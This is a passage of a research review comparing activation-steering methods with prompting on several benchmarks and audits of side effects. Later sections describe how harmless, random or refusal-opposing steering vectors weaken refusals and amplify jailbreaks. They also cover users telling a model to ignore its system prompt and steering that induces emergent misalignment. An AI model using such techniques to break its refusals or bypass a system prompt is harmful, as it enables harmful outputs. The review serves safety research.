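| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| BiPO vector | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

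Better training raised the promotion-only vector from last place to well above the difference of means. RePS, which also suppresses the original response, scored only 0.07 higher than the better-trained vector. A large gap between RePS and SSV on another benchmark may therefore come mostly from tuning rather than from the suppression term.

The judge's scores are noisy. In a check with five human raters, the raters' scores correlated at 0.57 with each other and at 0.58 with the judge's. Averaging over hundreds of concepts removes much of this noise, but not any bias the judge has toward one style of answer.

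### SteerScope: measuring side effects at every strength

*AxBench* measures side effects only on relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader benchmark, SteerScope, which covers 19 activation-steering methods, two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It also includes a control that computes a difference of means from shuffled labels.

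One of its 15 metrics measures how clearly the concept appears. Eleven measure side effects on relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, strict instruction following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. The last three measure transfer to other languages and dependence on the training data.

For each side effect, Yang and colleagues subtract the steered model's score from the unsteered model's and divide by the range of the scale, reversing the sign where a lower score is better. They average the eleven results to get the composite side effect, so a composite of 0.10 means that the metrics got worse by a tenth of their range on average. They compute the composite at up to 14 steering strengths per method and plot it against the concept score.

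The full curves appear only as graphs, but the appendices give exact scores at the strength where each method's harmonic mean was highest. The next table shows changes from the unsteered model on English instructions, for 50 concepts. "Combined" is the gain in the harmonic mean.

| Method | 2B: concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Combined | 9B: concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Combined |
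|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
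| SSV | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Linear probe | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| ODESteer | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The paper's main table for the 2B model omits every method with a combined gain below 0.1. This excludes the linear probe (0.086) and ODESteer (0.031), so the table doesn't show how badly the standard probe baseline did.

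### Which kinds of training helped

Yang and colleagues conclude that methods with learned interventions generally had better trade-offs than methods that compute a direction without optimisation. On the 2B model, the difference of means lost 0.84 points of relevance and 0.83 of fluency for each point it gained in concept score, while RePS, a learned method, lost 0.52 and 0.18. This comparison favours the difference of means, because RePS was steering the model much further.

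But learned interventions also include the linear probe and ODESteer, which learn to classify activations and did worse than the difference of means on both models. RePS, ReFT-r1 and FLAS did better. At least the first two of these train on the text the model should produce, so the useful distinction seems to be what a method is trained on, not whether it is trained.

SSV is the exception among the methods that train on output text. On the 9B model, it gained less than the probe and lost far more relevance. Two of its settings may explain why. The researchers used the same SSV learning rate for both models, although they adjusted the rate for RePS, ReFT-r1 and the probe. They also trained SSV on responses with and without the concept, and the responses without the concept don't train the vector to insert it. Wu and colleagues trained their much stronger version of SSV only on responses that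 contained the concept.

ODESteer's result is harder to explain, because it beat the difference of means by a wide margin on truthfulness in its own paper but hardly beat shuffled labels here. Weak steering is an unlikely cause, since the best strength was well inside the range tested. A shortage of data is more plausible, because the method fits a classifier to 8,000 features and each concept had 144 labelled responses. Taking one step instead of ten made little difference, with combined gains of 0.03 and 0.05 on the two models.

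### Why prompting stays ahead

A-PSR is the strongest activation method in the table. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) developed it in *Steer Like the LLM* after measuring how a prompt changes a model's activations. They found large changes at some tokens and hardly any at others, whereas most steering methods apply the same push at every token. Their method learns a direction and predicts from each activation how far to push along it. A-PSR does this at every layer.

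Heyman and Vandeputte report that their best versions compare well with prompting on *AxBench*, and SteerScope's combined scores support this: A-PSR scored higher than the written prompt by 0.10 on the 2B model and 0.15 on the 9B model. The comparison is less favorable when a wider set of side effects is counted. Across all 500 concepts, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. No activation method, at any strength on either model, expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt without a larger composite side effect.

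This result doesn't show that prompting is better in every respect. A-PSR inserts concepts more strongly than the prompt, and someone who needs that may accept the tradeoff. Unlike a prompt, a vector also has a strength that can be set anywhere along the curve.

The wording of the prompt matters too. The written prompt comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, which may include examples in it. The fixed prompt only tells the model to include the concept even if doing so makes no sense. A-PSR, RePS and FLAS all had higher combined scores than the fixed prompt on the 2B model, but only A-PSR did on the 9B model.

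### Metric weights and strength settings

Weighting all eleven side effects equally is arbitrary, since few users care as much about one measure of social bias as about fluency. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any competitor, including the fixed prompt and the fine-tuned models, had both a higher concept score and a lower side-effect composite than the written prompt. When all sets of weights were equally likely, no competitor did in 99.8% of draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, the figures were 89% and 92%.

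So the result does not depend on equal weights, although someone who cares about only one or two side effects could reach a different conclusion. Reweighting also cannot account for unmeasured effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tracked 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one behaviour often changed many others.

SteerScope picks each method's best steering strength on the same instructions it uses for scoring, which favours methods with 14 strengths to choose from over a prompt with only one. But it uses that strength for every concept, which puts vectors at a disadvantage if their best strength varies between concepts. *AxBench* instead chooses a strength for each concept using half of the instructions and tests it on the other half.

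The linear probe might also have done better at higher steering strengths. Its best result on the 9B model came at the highest strength tested.

### One layer in two models

SteerScope applies all single-layer methods at layer 20. That is 77% of the way through the 2B model but 48% of the way through the 9B model, so a difference in results between the two models may come from the layer's relative depth instead of model size.

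The results for S-PSR, the single-layer version of A-PSR, give an idea of how much this lowers scores. Its combined gain was 0.32 on the 2B model, about a third of A-PSR's, and 0.93 on the 9B model, about four-fifths. Wu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In both models, every vector in their table scored lower at the later layer. The difference of means lost 40–51% of its score, compared with 20–30% for RePS. The two layers were tested on different lists of concepts, but prompting scored about the same on both, so the lists were probably about equally hard.

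Layer 20 of the 2B model is therefore a poor place to evaluate vectors, and it especially disadvantages the difference of means. At layer 10, the RePS vector even beat the prompt, 0.76 to 0.70. A fair test would tune the layer for each method, as the strength is already tuned.

S-PSR varies its steering strength from token to token, while RePS applies the same strength at every token. At the same layer, RePS scored much higher than S-PSR on the 2B model (0.63 against 0.32) and slightly lower on the 9B model (0.88 against 0.93). The two methods also differ in their training, but varying the strength does not guarantee an improvement.

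Both models date from 2024 and are small. The only results here for larger models are from Wu and colleagues, who tested Gemma 3 12B and 27B. Prompting scored 1.49 on the 12B model and 1.55 on the 27B model, while the RePS vector scored 1.23 and 1.27. The vector reached 82–83% of the prompt's score, the same share as at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. These results give no sign that vectors catch up with prompting as models grow, though leading models are much larger than 27 billion parameters.

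### Less data and other languages

The ranking of trained methods also depends on how many examples they get. In a separate test on the 9B model, Yang and colleagues used 24 labelled responses per concept instead of 144. The combined gain was 0.91 for A-PSR, 0.58 for RePS, 0.23 for ReFT-r1, 0.21 for the difference of means and 0.17 for FLAS. With so few examples, the flow-based FLAS fell behind the difference of means. The written prompt, which needs no examples, gained 1.06.

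Interventions built from English examples mostly still inserted their concepts when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, but the answers strayed further from the question. For RePS on the 2B model, the concept gain fell only from 0.92 to 0.89, while the loss of relevance rose from 0.48 to 0.82. With a written prompt, the loss of relevance rose only from 0.11 to 0.20. The concept gain for FLAS on the 2B model, however, fell by more than half, from 1.06 to 0.47.

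### Broad aims and exact wording

Concept insertion rewards a model for mentioning, for example, apple trees in an answer about something else, so some loss of relevance is almost inevitable. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested targets closer to what a user might want, in personality, sentiment and language style.

Each target comes at three levels of detail. For autonomy, the broadest level is to express it, the second is to express it through self-directed choices, and the third is to use the word "self-authored". Judges scored the concept, instruction following and fluency from 0 to 4. The table shows the harmonic mean of these scores, averaged over the three areas and three models (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B).

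| Method | Broad aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |

For broad aims, the difference of means did about as well as RePS and a plain prompt, and at the second level it was slightly ahead. The large advantage that trained vectors have on *AxBench* almost disappears here. For exact wording, the difference of means was nearly useless. RePS worked somewhat because its training raises the probability of the particular words, but it scored less than half as much as a prompt.

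A user who wants a model to be warmer or more independent may therefore gain little from gradient training. There is a stronger case for it when the target is a narrow topic or a specific phrase, but prompts are also hardest to outperform for those targets.

### RealControlBench: rules, tools and reasoning

In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) moved the comparison to tasks with a practical outcome. They tested contrastive activation addition, a linear probe, two methods based on principal components, sparse-autoencoder features and inference-time intervention on attention heads. They did not test a vector trained on output text or a nonlinear method.

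The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, in that order. Format rules include writing in lowercase and avoiding commas. In the tool tasks, the model must call a tool, ask for missing information or explain that no suitable tool exists. For the follow-up row, it must also make a correct call once it receives the missing information or tool.

| Task | Unsteered | Prompt | Difference of means | Linear probe |
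|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format rules | 3.2 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 95.6 / 90.9 / 89.9 | 38.0 / 26.4 / 33.4 | 39.3 / 28.0 / 30.3 |
| Tool decision | 32.0 / 25.7 / 38.7 | 40.5 / 41.0 / 65.7 | 41.3 / 25.8 / 44.3 | 41.0 / 25.8 / 39.5 |
| Decision and follow-up | 13.0 / 2.0 / 20.5 | 24.5 / 20.8 / 45.3 | 18.3 / 2.3 / 25.3 | 17.5 / 1.8 / 21.3 |
| Tool use over many turns | 8.3 / 3.0 / 0.5 | 9.5 / 4.7 / 1.0 | 10.0 / 6.3 / 1.2 | 9.8 / 7.0 / 0.8 |
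| Mathematics (MATH500) | 81.4 / 48.6 / 50.4 | 79.3 / 52.1 / 47.9 | 83.9 / 46.1 / 50.4 | 84.3 / 51.8 / 51.1 |

Prompting easily beat the steering methods on format rules, even though Cai and colleagues chose each steering method's layer and strength on the same questions they used for scoring. Four of the steering methods made models write in lowercase 79–90% of the time, but none got a model to end its answer with "Hope this helps!". A constant vector suits the lowercase rule, which applies to every token, but it carries no information about when to add a closing sentence. Rules of that kind may need the uneven changes that Heyman and Vandeputte measured under prompting.

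The closing sentence is also the clearest case of a behavior that was easy to detect but that steering failed to produce. In Qwen3, probes on 650 of 1,152 attention heads perfectly distinguished prompts that included the instruction to write it from prompts that didn't. The head-based intervention, which used the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, still succeeded 0% of the time. Cai and colleagues suspect that the probes picked up superficial differences in the prompts, such as the wording of the added instruction.

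Steering did better relative to prompting on long tool conversations and mathematics, but the margins were small. Llama completed 42 of 600 conversations when steered with the probe and 28 when prompted. Gemma completed seven with the best steering methods and six with prompting. In mathematics, the probe was the best steering method on Llama and Qwen and tied for best on Gemma, but it beat the difference of means on Qwen by only one problem out of 280.

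A benchmark needs to measure more than the targeted behavior, as attempts to shorten the model's reasoning show. On Llama, the probe direction cut reasoning length by 23%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. Asking the model to be brief cut length by 30%, and accuracy fell only to 47.2%.

On RealControlBench, as on the other benchmarks, prompting is the stronger default when a task depends on following instructions. But its results do not reproduce their ranking of the two linear methods. In the 15 comparisons in the table, the difference of means won eight, the probe won six and they tied once, whereas on concept insertion the difference of means was far ahead. This may be because Cai and colleagues tuned the layer as well as the strength for each method, or because the tasks differ so much that no general ranking of the two exists.

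### When users work against the instruction

These comparisons assume that nobody is trying to undo the steering. Wu and colleagues tested suppression with and without an opponent. When a prompt asked for a concept that was meant to be suppressed, a system prompt forbidding the concept scored higher than the RePS vector in all six tests, for example 1.30 against 1.04 on Gemma 3 12B.

The ranking reversed when users told the model to ignore its system prompt. On 20 rules that a program could check, the system prompt scored 0.43 on the 12B model and 0.28 on the 27B model, while the vector scored 0.87 and 0.73. Larger models were more vulnerable, apparently because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. Repeating the system prompt after the user's message weakened it further against this attack. Against a different attack, which filled the prompt with examples of rule-breaking,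 placing the system prompt last worked about as well as the vector but sometimes led the model to reveal the system prompt.

This is the best evidence that steering has a practical advantage. Unlike a user who can only type messages, a developer who runs the model controls its activations.

### Methods without a common test

These benchmarks have no results for several methods from earlier sections, including K-Steering, the quadratic probes of WAQS, Curveball, INNSteer, UniSteer, adversarial representation engineering, and the vectors that Meek and colleagues trained with separate promotion and suppression losses. They also do not test whether adversarially trained models are harder to steer. BiPO has scores on *AxBench* concepts but not in SteerScope.

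Apart from RealControlBench, little work compares steering methods on reasoning. *ChainSearch* (2026) builds probe, difference-of-means and directly optimised vectors for a synthetic reasoning task. It scales them all to the same length, but this does not make their side effects equal.

The most important gap concerns dual objectives, which train a vector towards a concept while penalising changes on unrelated prompts. SSV, ReFT-r1 and RePS are trained without this penalty, and such changes lower their SteerScope scores. Wollschläger and colleagues used such a penalty for refusal vectors. Adding one to RePS and rerunning SteerScope's strength curves would show how much of prompting's lead comes from the missing penalty.

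## Audits of unintended effects

Audits aim to find the side effects of steering rather than to rank methods by them, as benchmarks do. Researchers take vectors that produce their intended effect, or that have no harmful purpose, and check what else changes in the model, especially whether it still refuses harmful requests. Most audits test difference-of-means vectors or other directions that need no optimisation, so there is less evidence about vectors trained by gradient descent. All the audited models have open weights and at most 70 billion parameters.

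### Side effects across nine areas

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 18 datasets in nine areas: refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviour (such as sycophancy), reasoning, honesty, and normative judgement (moral dilemmas and political opinions). They steered each model to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and measured all the other areas each time.

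Let y be a model's score on a dataset before steering and y′ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The benchmark's two measures are

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y) over the target datasets

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²) over all the other datasets

A vector that raises a score from 0.8 to 0.9 achieves half of the possible improvement, so its effectiveness is 0.5. If it changes the scores on three other datasets by 0, 0 and 0.3, its entanglement is 0.17, the root mean square of those changes. Squaring gives large changes extra weight and counts an improvement the same as a loss. It also stops random variation from cancelling out, so a vector with no side effects would still score above zero. Testing a random vector would show how far above zero, but none of the five methods tested is one.

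Of the five methods, two remove a difference-of-means direction from the activations, two add a principal component, and one is contrastive activation addition. The researchers discarded any setting with a KL divergence above 0.1 on harmless instructions.

Removing the difference of means suppressed refusals most effectively, with effectiveness above 50% in Llama and Qwen. No method exceeded 20% on bias. Side effects were largest in social behaviour and normative judgement, where entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama and was about 5% in the other two models. Entanglement in reasoning stayed below 2%. Many steering papers check only general knowledge or reasoning, which would have missed most of these changes.

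Some individual effects were much larger than the averages. Scores for social behaviour fell by up to 76%, and accuracy on moral dilemmas by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left by up to 28% and Llama's to the right by up to 25%. Side effects found in one model therefore don't reliably predict what the same kind of vector will do in another.

Without the KL filter, steering against refusal and hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Siu and colleagues then added a gate to steer only the prompts that seemed to need it, those whose activations had a cosine similarity to a stored vector that passed a threshold. For refusal, the gate kept the full effect and brought entanglement back to about the level seen with the KL filter. It worked badly for bias because the bias questions resembled ordinary instructions,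 and the gate switched on too often. In Llama, gated steering against hallucination still left the model partly jailbroken and more biased.

### Harmless vectors that weaken refusals

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at refusals. They built contrastive vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, none meant to affect refusals, and added each one to six models at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests, either unchanged or inside one of two simple jailbreak templates. A judge model classified each answer as harmful or not.

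The table shows how many percentage points steering changed the success rate on average, ignoring whether the rate rose or fell. The last column shows how much these changes shrank after the researchers removed each vector's overlap with the model's refusal direction.

| Model | No jailbreak | Template 1 | Template 2 | Reduction after removing overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 25% |
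| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 | 19% |

Without a jailbreak, steering typically had a small effect. It was dangerous mainly when combined with a jailbreak, and mainly in the three larger Qwen models. Across all settings, steering raised the success rate by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50. In the worst example, a self-awareness vector raised compliance in Qwen2.5 14B from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak, and to 80% with one.

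*Steering Externalities* (2026) found that vectors for everyday product goals also substantially increased the success of jailbreaks. The vectors were learned from harmless data to make models more compliant or have them write in the JSON data format. Steering lowered the probability of the opening words of a refusal and made the activations for harmful prompts more similar to those for harmless ones.

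Adding even a random vector to a model's activations can make it answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, if the vector is long enough. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added 1,000 random vectors, one at a time, while models answered 100 harmful requests. On average across vectors and requests, Llama 3 8B complied 17% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 10%. The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so these rates include only coherent harmful answers. Llama's rate ranged from 6% for requests for expert advice to 27% for malware. The paper's first version describes the overall effect as a rise from 0% to 2–27%, but the abstract of the version accepted at ICLR 2026 gives 1–13%.

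The researchers also steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, and the model complied with harmful requests 11% of the time. The paper's first version reports that these features were 2–4 points more harmful than random vectors under the same conditions, while the later abstract describes the two as comparable. Some of the most harmful features had harmless-sounding labels, such as "brand identity". A feature that made the model comply with one harmful request usually failed on others, so a developer could not list the dangerous features in advance.

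In these tests on all 100 requests, the random vectors were 1.5 to 2 times as long as the model's average activation, enough to overwrite much of what it had computed. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* used only strengths that left the text intact, and its random vectors changed the scores for the judged behaviours by only about 0.007 points on a 1-to-4 scale. Random vectors at ordinary strengths are probably a much smaller threat to refusals, although that study averaged over many behaviours and did not use jailbreaks.

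### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li, Fastowski and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each of their steering vectors and the model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. In every model except Qwen2.5 3B, this similarity predicted a vector's effect on the success rate of one jailbreak template, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The jailbreak succeeded more often with vectors that pointed against the refusal direction and less often with vectors that pointed along it.

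The same overlap affected responses to harmless prompts. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector, which points against the refusal direction, reduced wrong refusals. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points along the refusal direction, sharply increased them. A vector can appear to make a model safer just by making it refuse more often, on harmful and harmless prompts alike.

The removal experiment suggests that the overlap explains only part of the effect, despite such high correlations. Taking the refusal component out of each vector reduced the changes by only 11–25%. Some of what remained is sampling noise, since each success rate comes from 100 requests, but noise cannot explain an average change of 17 points in Qwen2.5 14B. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed component. Wollschläger and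 colleagues found evidence for both in their work on orthogonal refusal directions. The correlations also rest on few data points, only about nine vectors per model judging by the statistics reported for Qwen2.5 3B.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* contradicts the idea that overlap is a reliable guide. Across 47 to 52 working vectors in each of three models, it found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusals. The studies differ in their models and prompts, and the forecasting study judged refusals on borderline requests, without jailbreaks. Random vectors also broke refusals at high strengths, even though their cosine with any fixed direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A cosine near zero therefore does not show that a vector is safe, although a strongly negative one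 is a reason for more testing.

Optimisation may identify the harmful component of a steering vector better than a fixed refusal direction does. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, an ICML 2026 paper, searches for a direction whose removal from the vector restores safety while preserving the steering effect and keeping wrong refusals below a limit. It reports that removing one such direction restores safety with minimal loss of the intended behaviour.

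### A direct comparison on over-refusal

Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering could correct this, provided the model still refuses harmful ones. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) uses this problem to compare linear and trained vectors on the same data.

They distinguished three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that steering preserves the model's fluency, knowledge and mathematical ability. Control specificity means that it preserves a closely related behaviour, here the refusal of plainly harmful requests. Robust specificity means that it still preserves this behaviour when the prompts change, here by the addition of a jailbreak.

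The comparison covers the difference of means, a linear probe, ReFT-r1, SSV (the vector trained only to make the desired replies more likely) and PartialOR. PartialOR computes one difference of means for wrong refusals and another for justified refusals, makes the first orthogonal to the second, and removes the result from the activations. For the other four methods, the researchers protected justified refusals by adding examples of them to the training data. They chose the layer and strength that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with harmful ones.

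The next table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. The first two columns show how many more borderline requests the models answered, on the dataset used for training and on a different one. The last two show the change in safe responses.

| Method | Borderline, same dataset | Borderline, new dataset | MMLU | Harmful requests | Harmful requests with a jailbreak |
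|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | +17.0 | +24.8 | −2.3 | −2.5 | −18.8 |
| Linear probe | +15.0 | +27.5 | −2.0 | −4.3 | −16.0 |
| SSV | +9.5 | −1.3 | −11.3 | +1.8 | −12.3 |
| ReFT-r1 | +14.5 | +21.3 | −0.5 | −2.3 | −16.8 |
| PartialOR | +13.3 | +35.0 | −0.3 | +1.8 | −14.0 |

Every method except SSV reduced over-refusal on both datasets with little damage to general knowledge, and the models kept most of their refusals of plainly harmful requests. But every method made jailbreaks more effective in all four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, safe responses to jailbreaks fell from 55% to 27% with the difference of means and to 25% with the probe. Safe responses to ordinary harmful requests fell by only 4 and 10 points respectively, so testing only those requests would have understated the loss of safety.

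The difference of means and the probe gave nearly the same tradeoff between answering borderline requests and resisting jailbreaks. In Qwen, both raised the share of borderline requests answered by 10 points, while resistance to jailbreaks fell by 16 points with the difference of means and 14 with the probe. In Gemma, the probe had a smaller effect on both measures. The difference of means does much better than the probe on *AxBench* but not here, perhaps because refusing is a simpler target than mentioning an arbitrary topic.

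SSV, the only method trained purely on output text, did worst. It had the smallest effect on over-refusal and cut Qwen's MMLU score from 62% to 33%, so its smaller loss of jailbreak resistance doesn't count in its favor. As on *AxBench*, the training settings may explain the poor result, and the comparison didn't include a better-trained vector such as RePS. ReFT-r1, which combines a probe with training on outputs, had side effects close to those of the two linear methods. These data don't suggest that gradient training makes steering more specific.

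The explicit protection did not help much either. Results were similar without it, and PartialOR, which has the protection built in, still reduced resistance by 9 to 25 points, depending on the model. Like the penalty in worked example 2, the protection covered only the behaviour the researchers had specified, which here was refusing ordinary harmful requests.

Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation based on a plot of the activations' two main components, where harmful requests with a jailbreak lie much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones do. A vector that pushes the model towards complying with borderline requests will then also push it towards complying with harmful requests that use a jailbreak. However, the researchers compared the steered model only with the unsteered one, so the results don't show how much a random vector of the same size would have reduced resistance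 to jailbreaks.

### Narrow vectors and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Dunefsky (2025) found in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* that a steering vector optimised on a single example can do the same.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and four vectors, each trained by gradient descent to make one piece of harmful code more likely. The steered model then answered eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Since the code vectors alone often made the model refuse, Dunefsky added a second vector that suppressed refusals and tested that vector alone as a control.

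Steering with the code vectors made the model's answers far more harmful. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model used words containing "surveil" in 2 to 27 of 100 answers, depending on the vector, and words containing "suppress" in 3 to 19. Neither appeared in the answers produced without steering or with the control. Some changes were not specific to the code vectors, however. On gender roles, the word "nurturing" appeared in 26 answers with the control, compared with 2 to 33 with the code vectors and none without steering.

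At low steering strengths the model gave generally hostile answers, and at high strengths it began to write code and talk about hacking. Dunefsky suggests that a weak vector has to fit the conversation, so only its general meaning affects the answer, while a strong one replaces the conversation with the content of the training example. The four vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.37, so training did not always find the same misalignment direction.

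Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, used a difference of means instead. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 prompts, and averaged the differences between their activations to get a vector. Adding three times this vector to the original model's activations made it comply with harmful requests on many subjects. The table shows the percentage of requests in StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts, that received a harmful and coherent answer.

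| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

The steered models' answers were also more usable than those of the fine-tuned models because they contained less stray code. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the content of the training data mattered, not just the fine-tuning.

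Cao, Lou and colleagues conclude that steering causes more severe misalignment than fine-tuning, but the steering and fine-tuning they compared were not equally strong. In a separate test of steering strengths on Qwen3.5 27B, the vector at its natural size produced harmful answers to only 0.3% of requests. The rate peaked at 37.4% at 2.5 times that size and fell to zero at 5 times, where only four of 313 answers were coherent. At 3 times, the rate in this test was 12.8%, about half the figure in the main results, so other settings evidently matter as well.

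The two studies also used different kinds of questions. StrongREJECT consists of harmful requests, so a high score may mean only that the model has stopped refusing. Dunefsky's questions were harmless, so hostile answers to them are better evidence of broad misalignment. Because the studies also differed in their models and targets, their results cannot show whether optimised vectors are more likely than difference-of-means vectors to cause broad misalignment. However, both kinds of vector can spread a narrow behaviour to unrelated subjects.

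### What control vectors can rule out

Side effects also make it harder to tell whether steering worked as intended. A vector that makes a model less sycophantic may have made it more truthful or merely more likely to contradict people. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built an audit to distinguish between such explanations. They chose the statistical tests before seeing the results and scaled every vector to cause the same KL divergence, about 0.1, on neutral prompts.

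The main test compared a contrastive anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B with three kinds of control vector, using 320 of each kind. The first kind was random in all dimensions, and the second was random within the eight main components of the activations. For the third, a version of the shuffled-label control, the researchers randomly flipped the sign of the difference between each pair of examples before averaging the differences.

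The real vector moved the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 in log-odds. The table shows how close the controls came.

| Control | Typical size of cosine with the real vector | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Controls above the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within eight components | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Random signs | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

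On average, a completely random direction had 26.5% of the real vector's effect. A study that reported only the steered result would have attributed the whole effect to the concept. The real vector clearly beat the first two controls, but its advantage over the third (adjusted p = 0.016) missed the strict threshold of 0.01.

The sign-flipped controls did so well because many of them were near copies of the real vector. Suppose every pair of examples differed along exactly the same direction u. Any signed average of those differences would also lie along u, and after rescaling it would be either u or −u. Real pairs differ in other ways too. Luo and colleagues show that the typical cosine is approximately

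A = (root mean square of dᵢ·u) / (root mean square of |dᵢ|)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is the real vector at length 1. In this test A was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the part along u and the total length of the signed average shrink at the same rate.

A quarter of the sign-flipped vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and all four that outperformed it had similarities above 0.8. A vector's failure to outperform these controls is therefore weak evidence against it, because some controls are very similar to it. Researchers who use this control should report how similar the control vectors are to the original.

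Clearly outperforming random directions is only limited evidence that a steering vector's exact direction matters. Control vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect, and those near 0.5 had 85%, so many quite different directions work almost as well. This is consistent with the refusal vectors of Cheng and colleagues, which pointed in different directions but worked through nearly the same circuits.

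To distinguish truthfulness from a tendency to contradict the user, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They scored two models in two ways, by complete answer choices and by the likelihood of correct continuations. Steering helped in all four combinations of model and score when the user was wrong, but hurt in three of them when the user was right, so part of the vector's effect was to make the models disagree with the user.

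Human ratings of free text gave different results. The researchers had planned to use a judge model, but it agreed too poorly with the human raters. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which had failed both scored versions, stated the correct fact 17 points more often when the user was wrong and did no worse when the user was right. Qwen3-14B, which had passed one version, barely changed. Whether a vector passes an audit can therefore depend on how researchers measure the behaviour.

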